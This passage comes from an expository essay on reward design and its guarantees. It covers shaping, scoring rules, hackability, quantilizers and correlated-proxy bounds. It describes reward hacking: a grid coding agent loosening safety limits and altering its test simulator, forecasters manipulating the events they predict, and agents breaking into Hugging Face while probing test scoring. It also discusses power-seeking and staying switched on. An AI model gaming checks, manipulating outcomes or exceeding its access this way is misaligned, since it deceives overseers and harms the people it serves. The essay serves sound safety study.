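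Looks suggested weighting data differently, with zero weight for progress on pseudorandom sequences and more for progress on books or images of faces. He called this less elegant but perhaps more practical. It would block the device as described, but the designer would have to specify which data matter, which the simple goal was largely meant to avoid. According to Arbital, after such a patch the next-highest-scoring option is often very similar to the one the designer excluded. An agent rewarded for progress on faces might scramble pictures of faces and then unscramble them.

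### Why people overlook such options

Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* offers some guesses about why an able researcher would miss the encryption device. People may search mainly for options they would like. Someone trying to open a stuck jar, for example, never thinks of dynamite. Arbital acknowledges that chess players regularly find the moves they would least like their opponents to make, but suggests that seeing the board from the other side may take deliberate effort, which people may not make for a machine they feel warmly about. Another guess is that people overlook such options because they are strange. Hardly any everyday problem can be solved with tiny molecular objects, so people don't look there.

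A simpler possibility is that people never search for alternatives. They notice that X increases U and conclude that an agent maximising U will do X, although this follows only if nothing else increases U more. According to Arbital, this fits the way people talk about such proposals, but many resist the point even after hearing it. Someone devoted to a noble goal may hear "an agent that maximises only this would be harmful" as "this goal is bad".

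These are informal guesses from watching debates, and Arbital presents them that way. The argument about X′ doesn't depend on them, because a designer with no psychological blind spots would still have to rule out options that only a better planner could find.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test scored them, not to steal the answers. Many of the agents that looked for ways to cheat had been given tasks that, by mistake, had no legitimate solution.

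### How much must a safe reward contain?

Schmidhuber's goal fits in one sentence, and a designer might hope to rule out a harmful X′ by writing a longer, more careful reward. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) examine how much longer the reward would have to be.

In the paper's model, a policy leads to an outcome, possibly with some randomness. For a coding agent, an outcome is the entire future record of prompts, data and logs. The true objective R* gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer, who doesn't know which environment the agent will face, gives the agent some information about R*, which becomes the proxy reward R. The agent then learns the environment completely and plays a best response to R. Both R and R* depend only on the outcome, not on how the agent reached it, which is what "consequentialist" means in the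 title.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. In the first, the designer chooses a policy with no information about the environment or R*. For example, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. They call the expected true value of the best such policy the contemporary value, V₀, because it represents the designer's situation before any AI is at work. In the second, an agent with full knowledge of the environment maximises a reward function chosen with no information about R*. For example, a superintelligent robot whose reward came from an untrained network applied to its camera images would rearrange the world to produce whatever images scored highest, and people would have no reason to like the result. The expected true value in this case is the primordial value.

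An agent's performance is catastrophic, in a technical sense, if its expected true value falls below a threshold t, which lies between the primordial value (plus half its standard deviation) and V₀. If a designer sets t equal to V₀, an agent counts as catastrophic even if it does only slightly worse than no agent at all. Marklund and colleagues assume there is a gap between the two baselines. The robot example makes this assumption plausible, but they don't prove it for any real environment.

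One example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If it does nothing, the grid runs as before, and if it makes random changes, it is unlikely to get any of them accepted. Suppose the reward is higher when there are fewer outages and when the software passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. A very capable agent could loosen the limits so that outages become rarer, and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. It would then score well while making a disastrous blackout much more likely.

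Theorem 1 gives a lower bound on the information that R must contain about R* if the agent is to avoid catastrophe:

I(R*; R) ≥ (1/a) × d(t ‖ q)

The left side is the mutual information between R* and R, measured in bits. If the designer conveys R* through a message of fixed length, such as a data set of human choices, the message must contain at least this many bits. On the right, q is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. The function d, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are:

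d(t ‖ q) = t log₂(t/q) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − q))

The remaining quantity, a, measures attainability. For each outcome, there is a highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about. This probability is averaged over the environments the agent might face, and a is the largest average for any outcome. If no particular outcome is likely to be attainable, a is small and the bound is large.

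The theorem also requires that the true values of different outcomes be independent draws from the same distribution, and that R* be independent of what the environment makes attainable.

### The toy case, with numbers

Marklund and colleagues explain the bound with a simplified case. Each outcome is either safe, with a true value of 1, or unsafe, with a value of 0. Suppose that 1% of outcomes are safe, that each outcome has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable, and that 90% of policies lead to safe outcomes. An agent that picks a policy blindly is then safe 90% of the time, so V₀ is 0.9. An agent that knows the environment and maximises an arbitrary reward ends up at an arbitrary attainable outcome, which is safe 1% of the time. The designer wants the agent to be safe at least 80% of the time.

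Now suppose we sort the outcomes at random into 1,000 groups and make only one group, chosen at random, attainable. Each outcome has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being attainable as before. The agent will discover which group it is, but the designer has to write the reward without knowing. The agent then picks the outcome in that group that R ranks highest. So for the result to be safe 80% of the time, R must rank a safe outcome highest in about 800 of the 1,000 groups.

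An uninformed ranking would do this in about ten groups, or 1% of them. Raising the rate from 1% to 80% takes at least d(0.8 ‖ 0.01) = 4.6 bits per group. (The half standard deviation in the theorem allows for negative values, which don't occur here, so q is just 0.01.) Because the groups are independent, information about one doesn't help with another, so the total is at least 4,600 bits. The designer can't reduce this total by concentrating on some of the groups, since each further percentage point of safety within a group takes more bits than the last. If the designer can convey only 100 bits, the agent will be safe less than 7% of the time, compared with 90% if it acts blindly.

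A designer who knew which group would be attainable would need to convey only 4.6 bits. In this model, the reward must be 1,000 times as long because the designer can't foresee what the agent will be able to do.

The numbers for real tasks are much less certain. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for their coding agent, specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and the designer might have to provide for millions or billions of outcomes. However, the factor d in the theorem depends on the number of bits needed to pick out some safe outcome, which can be far fewer than the number needed to describe it in full. If one outcome in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough, so providing for a billion outcomes would take 20 billion bits, or 2.5 gigabytes. Picking out a safe outcome would take more than a terabyte only if safe outcomes were rarer than one in 2 to the power of eight trillion.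 This is conceivable if nearly every possible record of the future is meaningless noise, but a designer could exclude most of the noise with one short rule if the model allowed such rules.

### What if similar outcomes have similar values?

The model doesn't allow them because it treats the values of different outcomes as independent. An agent that learns how bad a blackout at 3:00 would be therefore learns nothing about how bad one at 3:01 would be. No person's preferences are like this, and Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the assumption as a limitation.

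Theorem 2 relaxes the assumption. It divides the outcomes into cells, and the agent knows the division. All outcomes in a cell have the same true value, so information about one applies to all of them. The values of different cells are still independent. The bound has the same form as before, but *a* now measures the attainability of cells, which is the highest probability with which the agent can make the outcome fall in a given cell, again averaged over environments.

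How much this helps depends on whether the outcomes in a cell become attainable together. In the toy case, if each outcome's attainability is independent of the others' and each cell holds ten outcomes, a cell has about a 1 in 100 chance of containing at least one attainable outcome, and the bound falls from 4,600 bits to about 460. With 1,000 outcomes per cell, the chance is 63% and the bound is about 7 bits. But if the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, a cell is no easier to reach than a single outcome, and the bound stays at 4,600 bits whatever the cell size.

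Marklund and colleagues expect something close to this last case when the environment is deterministic, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable, and they conclude that generalisation is unlikely to help the designer. This is reasonable if the outcomes in a cell are physically alike. But outcomes share a cell because the designer values them equally, and they can be very different physically. "The grid ran all year and nobody was hurt" fits a huge variety of records, and a capable agent could almost always bring about one of them. With cells that broad, the bound could be small enough to be no obstacle.

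Real preferences also generalise between cells, which Theorem 2 rules out. Someone who objects to a blackout in a hospital probably objects to one in a school for much the same reasons. Arbital, however, argues that human values are so intricate that no simple reward has its maximum in the right place, just as nobody should expect a 1,000-byte program to reproduce the text of *Hamlet*. The disagreement is about how well a modest amount of information about people's preferences generalises, and neither theorem measures that.

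Both theorems also assume that the designer fixes the reward in advance. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent might do better by asking the designer about doubtful outcomes while it works, and they prove that limiting how hard the agent optimises can make even a poorly informed reward useful. The theorems don't cover an agent trained to imitate people's actions, because its reward doesn't score outcomes. They also may not cover many current systems, which train for a limited time and then run with fixed parameters, without explicitly maximising any reward. Some researchers worry that such systems could behave as if they were maximising a reward, and Marklund and colleagues leave open when such systems would be safe.

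## Which properties of a reward hold for every optimal agent?

A designer who can't list an agent's options can sometimes still prove that every best response to a reward has a certain property. In the sorting example, every best response keeps to the three-second limit. Researchers have proved similar but less obvious results about bonuses, forecasts and bids.

### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

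In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. It collected the reward whenever it rode towards the goal and lost nothing when it rode away.

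Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, describe a kind of bonus that can't have this effect. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is usually a rough guess at how promising the state is. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives, on top of the original reward, the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. The agent gains by entering a promising state and pays the gain back when it leaves.

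To see why this is safe, add up the discounted bonuses along any path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so it cancels. If the potentials are bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero as the path gets longer, which leaves only −Φ(s₀). The agent's choices don't affect this term, so every policy's return from s₀ changes by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

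For example, suppose there are three states: Start, Middle and Goal. From Start, the agent can stay or move to Middle. From Middle, it can move back to Start or on to Goal, which pays 10 and ends the run. Nothing else pays, and γ is 0.9. A careless designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move from Start to Middle. A more careful one uses the potentials Φ(Start) = 2, Φ(Middle) = 5 and Φ(Goal) = 0, so that moving from Start to Middle pays 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, moving back costs 3.2, and moving on to Goal costs 5. The total rewards are:

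| Behaviour | Original reward | With bonus of 3 | With potentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight to Goal | 9 | 12 | 7 |
| Shuttle between Start and Middle forever | 0 | 15.8 | −2 |
| Stay at Start forever | 0 | 0 | −2 |

With the careless bonus, the best response never reaches the goal. With the potentials, every total is exactly 2 lower than under the original reward, because Φ(Start) is 2.

The potential of Goal has to be zero because the run ends there, so no later bonus subtracts it. If Φ(Goal) were −20, going straight to Goal would earn −9.2 and shuttling would still earn −2, so the agent would shuttle. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the original theorem doesn't include this condition, which Grześ added in 2017, and that a designer who learns the potential from data has to impose it explicitly. The designer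 can also change the potential during training if each bonus uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters, because the intermediate potentials still cancel when the bonuses are summed.

The designer doesn't need to know how to solve the task, and a poor guess at Φ doesn't change which policies are optimal. A poor guess may still affect the response the agent learns. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily.

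Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the environment, no other change of this kind is guaranteed to preserve the best policies, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant. A penalty of 1 for moving from Middle back to Start would be harmless in the example, but it could make the agent give up on the goal in an environment where the only route there included that move.

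*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes every change to a reward that keeps the same actions optimal in one fixed environment. The designer can assign any number Ψ(s) to each state, then choose rewards so that each optimal action's expected reward, plus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state, equals Ψ(s), while every other action's total is lower. This gives the designer much more freedom, but to use it they must already know which actions are optimal.

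Many bonuses that designers use don't have the potential form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies rewards written by language models, which may include terms such as a penalty for making no progress, and says that these rewards carry no guarantee of this kind. Even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which route the agent prefers.

### Rewards for honest forecasts

The shaping theorem says that two rewards have the same best responses, without saying what those are. For forecasts, a designer can prove more. Suppose an agent reports a probability q that a delivery will arrive on time. Let x be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and let the reward be 1 − (x − q)². If the agent believes the probability is p, it expects to earn

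p[1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p)[1 − q²] = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on the report. It is zero when q = p and lowers the reward otherwise, so the agent does best by reporting what it believes. If p is 0.7, reporting 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, and reporting 1 earns 0.70.

This depends on squaring the error. If the reward were 1 − |x − q|, an agent that believes the probability is 0.7 would expect a reward of 0.58 for reporting 0.7 and 0.70 for reporting 1, so every optimal agent with that belief would exaggerate its confidence.

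A reward that makes the truthful report the only best one is called a strictly proper scoring rule. The squared version is equivalent to the Brier score, which meteorologists use. Another example is the logarithmic rule, where the reward is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that training a language model to predict text minimizes the negative of this reward.

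The result holds however much better informed the agent is, because the designer doesn't have to know p or how the agent arrived at it. But it guarantees only that the agent's report is honest. An agent that wrongly believes the probability is 0.7 will also do best by reporting 0.7, and the designer can't predict the report in advance.

### When the forecaster can influence the event

The term p(1 − p) in the expected reward above measures how uncertain the event is. If the forecaster can't affect the event, this term is fixed, and only the honesty of the forecast changes the expected reward. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces the assumption that the forecaster can't affect the event to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, which stated it explicitly. Most later work leaves it unstated.

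Without the assumption, the agent can earn more by making the event easier to predict. The delivery forecaster earns 0.79 by honestly reporting 0.7. If it can cancel the van, it can report 0 and earn 1.

Sometimes publishing the forecast is influence enough. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely. If the forecast is q, a run happens with probability

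f(q) = q − 1.5(q − 0.1)(q − 0.6)(q − 0.9)

The three forecasts of a run that are accurate once readers have reacted are 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the squared rule, the AI earns 0.91, 0.76 and 0.91 for them. But if it reports that a run is certain, the probability of a run becomes 94.6% and the AI earns 0.946. The forecast that earns the most is therefore inaccurate and makes a run nearly certain, although a forecast of 10% would have been accurate and kept the risk at 10%.

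The same problem arises with other scoring rules. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the best report almost never matches the probabilities it brings about, except possibly when it gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. When there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a scoring rule can be designed to make the error arbitrarily small, but it has to make accuracy exponentially more valuable at some probabilities than at others, which is impractical. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) also finds that strictly proper rules fail to deter manipulation, but it constructs a class of rules that does deter it in a model that includes audits.

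Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm in which the forecaster's advice determines a decision. A manager asks for the probability that each of two projects will succeed and picks the one with the higher forecast. The true probabilities are 50% and 25%. If the forecaster reports these honestly, the manager picks the first project and the forecaster expects a score of 0.75. If it instead reports 20% for the first and 25% for the second, the manager picks the second, which is easier to predict, and the forecaster expects about 0.81. The forecast for the second project is accurate, and nobody can check the false forecast for the first because that project is never carried out.

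One remedy is to pay the forecaster according to how well the chosen project does, plus a small reward for accuracy. This works if the manager knows a minimum gap between the projects' expected results and keeps the accuracy reward below it. Another remedy is to estimate the p(1 − p) term from repeated outcomes and correct for it, so that the forecaster no longer earns more when events are predictable. In the example, the false report would then earn the same as the honest one.

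### Truthful bids

In economics, mechanism design is the design of rules with predictable best responses. Its best-known example is the second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Each bidder submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose a painting is worth 100 to you, and the highest bidder wins it but pays only m, the highest bid from anyone else. Bidding 120 instead of 100 changes the result only when m is between 100 and 120, and then you win but pay more than the painting is worth to you. Bidding 80 instead of 100 changes the result only when m is between 80 and 100, and then you miss a painting you could have had at a profit. Bidding 100 is therefore at least as good as any other bid, whatever the others do.

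The seller can work this out without knowing what the painting is worth to anyone, and a brilliant bidder has no better strategy than an ordinary one. But other bids can sometimes do as well as a truthful one. A bidder who knows that m is 50 can bid any amount above 50 with the same result. The argument also assumes that the bidders act separately. If the only two bidders value the painting at 100 and 90, they can agree that the second will bid nothing, and then share what the first saves.

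### What most rewards have in common

A designer can sometimes say something about best responses without knowing the reward. Suppose an agent stands at a fork where the left path leads to one room and the right path leads to a hall with three rooms. Each room gives a different reward, and the agent can enter only one. There are 24 ways to assign four given rewards to the rooms, and in 18 of them the largest reward is in one of the hall's three rooms. So if the agent doesn't mind how long the walk takes, its best response is to go right in three-quarters of the assignments.

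*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) generalises this kind of counting to prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. If the left room stands for being switched off and the other rooms for what an agent could do while on, then staying on is optimal under most reward functions.

The result holds only if the larger set of options contains something equivalent to a copy of the smaller one, as the hall contains a single room, and the agent cares enough about later rewards. For example, if the hall adds one step and the four rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, going right is best with probability 0.75γ, which is below one half when γ is less than two-thirds. The theorem's claims about long-run options apply to agents that discount the future very little.

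"Most" here means most of the possible assignments of the rewards, counted equally, but designers don't choose rewards at random. A designer who puts the largest reward in the left room gets an agent that goes left. So we can use the theorem to predict behavior when we know nothing about how a reward relates to the available options, but a prediction should also use anything we do know.

Applying the theorem to trained systems is harder to justify because it concerns optimal policies, and training may produce something quite different. Turner later argued, in the essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that the system need not come to pursue reward. Turner and Tadepalli extended the counting argument to agents that aren't optimal, as long as changing their parameters can redirect them towards different outcomes easily enough.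 Whether a given training process produces such an agent is an empirical question.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Designers would most like to prove that any improvement on the proxy reward is at least harmless by the true objective. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, show how rarely this is possible. They call a proxy R and a true objective R* hackable if there are two policies that they rank in opposite orders:

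V(π, R) < V(π′, R) but V(π, R*) > V(π′, R*)

A proxy reward R and a true reward R* are unhackable if moving to a policy that scores higher on R never lowers the score on R*.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two, while the owner prefers the other two. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom seems safe. It ignores the kitchen, but it never ranks any two of the eight possible sets of rooms in the opposite order to the owner.

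This safety disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, while another never cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 60% of the time. The second scores higher on the proxy, 0.6 to 0.5, but the owner prefers the first because it cleans 1.5 rooms on average instead of 0.6.

The same thing happens in every environment. The argument is short if the agent can choose randomly between whole policies at the start. Suppose R and R* are unhackable and neither gives all policies the same score. Then some policy is best on both, because otherwise the two rewards would rank the best policy for R and the best policy for R* in opposite orders. For the same reason, some policy is worst on both. We can rescale both rewards so that the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. By choosing between these two policies with the right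 probabilities, the agent can get any average score between 0 and 1, and that score will be the same on both rewards.

Now suppose some other policy scores 0.3 on the proxy and 0.6 on the true objective. The random mixture that scores 0.45 on both does better than this policy on the proxy but worse on the true objective, so the rewards are hackable. This can be avoided only if every policy has the same score on both rewards.

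Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove the corresponding result for policies that choose their actions at random in each state. Over all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true objective does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. A designer can produce a proxy with the same ranking by adding a potential-based bonus to the true objective, but needs the true objective to do that. The same result holds for only the policies that come close to the best proxy score, and for only those that are nearly deterministic.

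Limiting the agent to a finite list of policies helps. Skalse, Howe and colleagues prove that if at least two policies on the list behave differently, every true objective has an unhackable proxy that isn't trivial and doesn't merely copy the true ranking. The robot that can't act at random is one example.

They acknowledge that the definition is strict. It counts a pair of policies even if the difference between them is tiny or no learner would find one of them. They remark that an agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change, yet a policy that solved it but left the dishes dirty would make the dishwashing reward hackable.

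A hackable proxy can still have a good best response. Suppose the owner values cleaning the three rooms at 1, 1.5 and 3, and the proxy assigns 1 to each. The proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, and the owner disagrees. But both rank cleaning all three rooms highest, so an agent that finds the best response does exactly what the owner wants. The disagreement matters only for an agent that doesn't find it. Abel and colleagues similarly note that defining a task only by its best policy doesn't determine whether walking into a fire is worse than standing still.

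### The right environment and an optimal agent

All these theorems assume that the model matches the real environment. Their conclusions don't hold for the forecaster who can cancel the van or the bidders who collude, because the model left out those actions.

A smaller mismatch can be just as damaging. Suppose that in the designer's simulator an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. One reward pays 2 for reaching A and nothing for B, and another pays nothing for A and 2 for B. Both pay 1 on average, so they have the same best responses in the simulator, and an optimal agent's behaviour there can't show which reward it has. If the action really leads to A 90% of the time, it is worth 1.8 under the first reward and 0.2 under the second. In their paper on invariance, Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that two rewards that depend on the state the agent reaches can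 agree on the average value of every action in the modelled environment and differ by any amount wherever the real probabilities are different.

Potential-based shaping is less sensitive to errors in the model, because the bonuses cancel whatever the transition probabilities are. But the model still has to be right about when a run ends. If a time limit stops the three-state agent after one move, it gets 2.5 for moving to Middle and −0.2 for staying at Start, although the original reward is zero for both.

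The theorems also assume that the agent is optimal, and some are more robust than others to small departures from optimality. A policy that falls 0.5 short of the best total still falls exactly 0.5 short after potential-based shaping. Under the squared scoring rule, misreporting a probability by 0.1 lowers the average reward by only 0.01, so a forecaster that earns within 0.01 of the best reward may be off by 0.1. At the fork, if the best room off the hall gives only 0.01 more reward than the left room, an agent that settles for coming within 0.01 of the maximum may go either way. Current agents, such as the coding agent described earlier, can fall much further short of the maximum.

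## What bounds on the outcome hold without predicting the policy?

Designers also look for guarantees that don't assume an optimal agent. They can bound the harm that any policy could do, regardless of the agent's skill or intent. If that bound is too weak to be useful, they can keep the agent close to a base policy whose behaviour is known and trusted, and bound how much worse the results can be than under that policy.

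### A cap on the harm of every policy

Let c(s, a) be the harm that action a causes in state s. Suppose the designer finds a function B, never negative, such that

B(s) ≥ c(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) B(s′)

for every state s and every action a. Then the expected total of discounted harm from s onwards is at most B(s), whatever policy the agent follows.

This is because, whatever action the agent takes in its starting state s₀, B(s₀) is at least the harm from that action plus γ times the expected value of B(s₁). B(s₁) is in turn at least the harm from the second action plus γ times the expected value of B(s₂), and so on. After any number of steps, B(s₀) is at least the expected harm so far plus a remainder that can't be negative. The argument doesn't depend on the agent's reward or its skill at planning.

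Suppose an agent runs a machine, and an accident costs 1 and ends the run. The riskiest action leads to an accident at the next step with probability 0.01, and γ is 0.9. B is 1 for the accident itself, since nothing more can go wrong afterwards. For normal operation, B has to satisfy

B ≥ 0.9 × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × B)

The smallest solution is 0.009/0.109, or about 0.083. Safer actions make the right-hand side smaller, so they satisfy the inequality too. The expected discounted harm is therefore at most 0.083 under any policy.

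The designer doesn't need the smallest B. A guess of 0.1 also works, because 0.9 × (0.01 + 0.099) is about 0.098, which is less than 0.1. Finding the smallest B means solving the planning problem of an agent that tries to cause accidents, but checking a guess takes only one step of lookahead for each state and action.

The bound of 0.083 is low partly because of the discount. An agent that takes the riskiest action at every step has a 63% chance of an accident within 100 steps, but with γ at 0.9, most of those accidents come too late to count for much. If γ is 0.99, the bound rises to 0.50.

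The bound fails if the agent can take an action the model leaves out, even though the designer checked every action in the model. Suppose the agent can also switch off the machine's safety guard, which causes an accident half the time. The first step alone then contributes 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, more than five times the supposed maximum.

A bound can also be correct but useless. If a coding agent can run any command, one of those commands deletes the company's files, so B has to be large even if the agent would never run that command. The designer can tighten the bound by removing the agent's ability to run it. Otherwise, a tighter bound has to use some information about how the agent behaves.

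### Sampling from the best of a trusted policy

Suppose an agent's task is to make money on the stock market, and its reward doesn't depend on whether it causes a crash. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses this example to introduce quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor proposed while working there. *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as an agent that ranks the base policy's possible actions by their expected proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q.

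Suppose the base policy draws trading plans the way human traders do, and one plan in a million causes a crash. A quantilizer with q = 1% picks only from the top 1% of those plans by profit, so each of these is 100 times as likely as before and the rest have probability zero. The chance of a crash is therefore at most 100 in a million, or 1 in 10,000, even if every plan that causes a crash ranks near the top. An agent that maximised profit might choose a crash every time. The same reasoning applies to any harm measured on a scale that is never negative, including harms the designer hasn't thought of: the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it is under the base policy.

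No other rule with the same guarantee as the quantilizer does better on the proxy. The guarantee must hold for every possible cost function, including one that assigns a cost of 1 to any single plan and 0 to all others. So no plan's probability can exceed 1/q times its probability under the base policy, and the quantilizer gives the highest-ranked plans exactly that much.

Lowering q raises both expected profit and possible risk, but the risk grows faster. If the plans' expected profits follow a bell curve, the top 10% average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, the top 1% average 2.67, and the top 0.1% average 3.37. Each tenfold cut in q multiplies the possible risk by ten and adds less profit than the one before. When q reaches one in a million, the bound on the probability of a crash is 1, so it no longer limits the risk.

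The guarantee depends on the base policy. If human traders often did something harmful that the reward ignored, 1/q would multiply a large expected harm. *When to use quantilization* argues that such harms should be unusual, because a teacher may forget to include some failures in the reward but ought to remember the mistakes they often make themselves. The reward would then penalize the common mistakes, and the expected harm from the rare ones would be at most 1/q times what it is under the base policy.

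A quantilizer also has to choose among whole plans. If it picked separately from the top half of actions at each of ten steps, some sequences of actions could become 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely, rather than twice. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to problems with many steps, shows that the resulting policy can depend on the current state alone, and gives a polynomial-time method for computing it. A cruder approach is to collect demonstrations from people, rank them by the proxy reward and train the agent to imitate only the top fraction.

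### Proxies that correlate with the true objective

Quantilizers protect against any kind of harm, including harm unrelated to the proxy. But designers usually choose a proxy because it correlates with the true objective in familiar situations. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) use this correlation in *Correlated Proxies* to bound the true objective itself.

One of their examples is a simulated motorway where a few self-driving cars can help smooth the traffic. The true objective is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But when the self-driving cars learned to maximise average speed, they blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

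The bound uses the occupancy measure μ(s, a), which is the share of time that a policy π spends taking action a in state s, with later steps counting for less. The policy's average reward per step, J(π, R), is the sum of μ(s, a) × R(s, a). Write π₀ for the base policy and μ₀ for its occupancy measure. A proxy R is r-correlated if it has a positive ordinary correlation coefficient r with the true objective R* over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The two rewards can disagree by any amount elsewhere. This is a much weaker condition than unhackability, which requires that R and R* never rank two policies in opposite orders.

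The distance between the two policies is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

χ²(μ ‖ μ₀) = Σ (μ(s, a) − μ₀(s, a))² / μ₀(s, a)

The divergence is zero if the two policies spend their time identically, and very large if the new policy often does something that the base policy almost never does. If the new policy does only things that take up a fraction q of the base policy's time, and does them in the same proportions, the divergence is 1/q − 1. That is 0.25 when q is four-fifths, 1 when q is half and 99 when q is a hundredth.

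Let σ and σ* be the standard deviations of R and R* under the base policy. Theorem 5.1 says that every policy π that never does anything the base policy never does satisfies

[J(π, R*) − J(π₀, R*)] / σ* ≥ (1/r) × { [J(π, R) − J(π₀, R)] / σ − √[(1 − r²) × χ²(μ ‖ μ₀)] }

The left-hand side is the improvement in the true objective. The designer can estimate everything on the right except r by running the two policies and recording the proxy reward, without having to predict or understand the new policy.

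The proof is short. Rescale the two rewards so that under the base policy each has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and call the results Z and Z*. The average of Z × Z* under the base policy is then r. Let D = Z − rZ*. Under the base policy, D has mean 0 and variance 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r². Its average under the new policy is

Σ μD = Σ (μ − μ₀)D = Σ (√μ₀ × D) × ((μ − μ₀)/√μ₀) ≤ √(Σ μ₀D²) × √(Σ (μ − μ₀)²/μ₀) = √[(1 − r²) × χ²]

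The first step works because D averages zero under the base policy. The inequality is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds the sum of the term-by-term products of two lists of numbers by the square root of one list's sum of squares times the square root of the other's. The average of D under the new policy also equals the gain in the proxy minus r times the gain in the true objective, with both gains measured in standard deviations. Rearranging gives the theorem.

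Suppose r is 0.8, so √(1 − r²) is 0.6. Under the base policy, the standard deviation is 10 km/h for average speed and 8 minutes for commute time. A new policy raises average speed by 4 km/h, or 0.4 standard deviations. If χ² is 0.25, the theorem guarantees an improvement of at least (0.4 − 0.6 × 0.5)/0.8 = 0.125 standard deviations, so the average commute is at least one minute shorter. If χ² is 1, the bound is (0.4 − 0.6)/0.8 = −0.25 standard deviations, so the average commute could be up to two minutes longer despite the same increase in speed.

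The theorem doesn't help with a policy that blocks the on-ramp, because human drivers hardly ever stop there indefinitely. If they spend a millionth of their time doing so and the new policy spends a tenth, χ² is about 10,000. Speed would then have to rise by more than 60 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement.

A weaker correlation reduces the guaranteed gain, despite the factor 1/r, because it also increases the amount subtracted. By the same Cauchy–Schwarz argument, the gain in the proxy can't exceed √χ² standard deviations, so the guaranteed gain can't exceed (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √χ². That coefficient is 0.5 when r is 0.8 and 0.15 when r is 0.3.

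Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for every r between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy beats the base policy on both rewards but the theorem can't certify any policy as an improvement. The designer can still safely maximise the theorem's lower bound. The bound is zero for the base policy, so the policy that maximises it is never worse than the base policy by the true objective. But this guarantee requires a trustworthy value for r, and measuring r requires at least a sample of judgements by the true objective.

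### How well the limit works in practice

Engineers who train chatbots already limit how far the new policy can move from a base policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a network called a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and its output becomes the chatbot's reward. Training then subtracts from this reward a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new policy's action probabilities and the base policy's.

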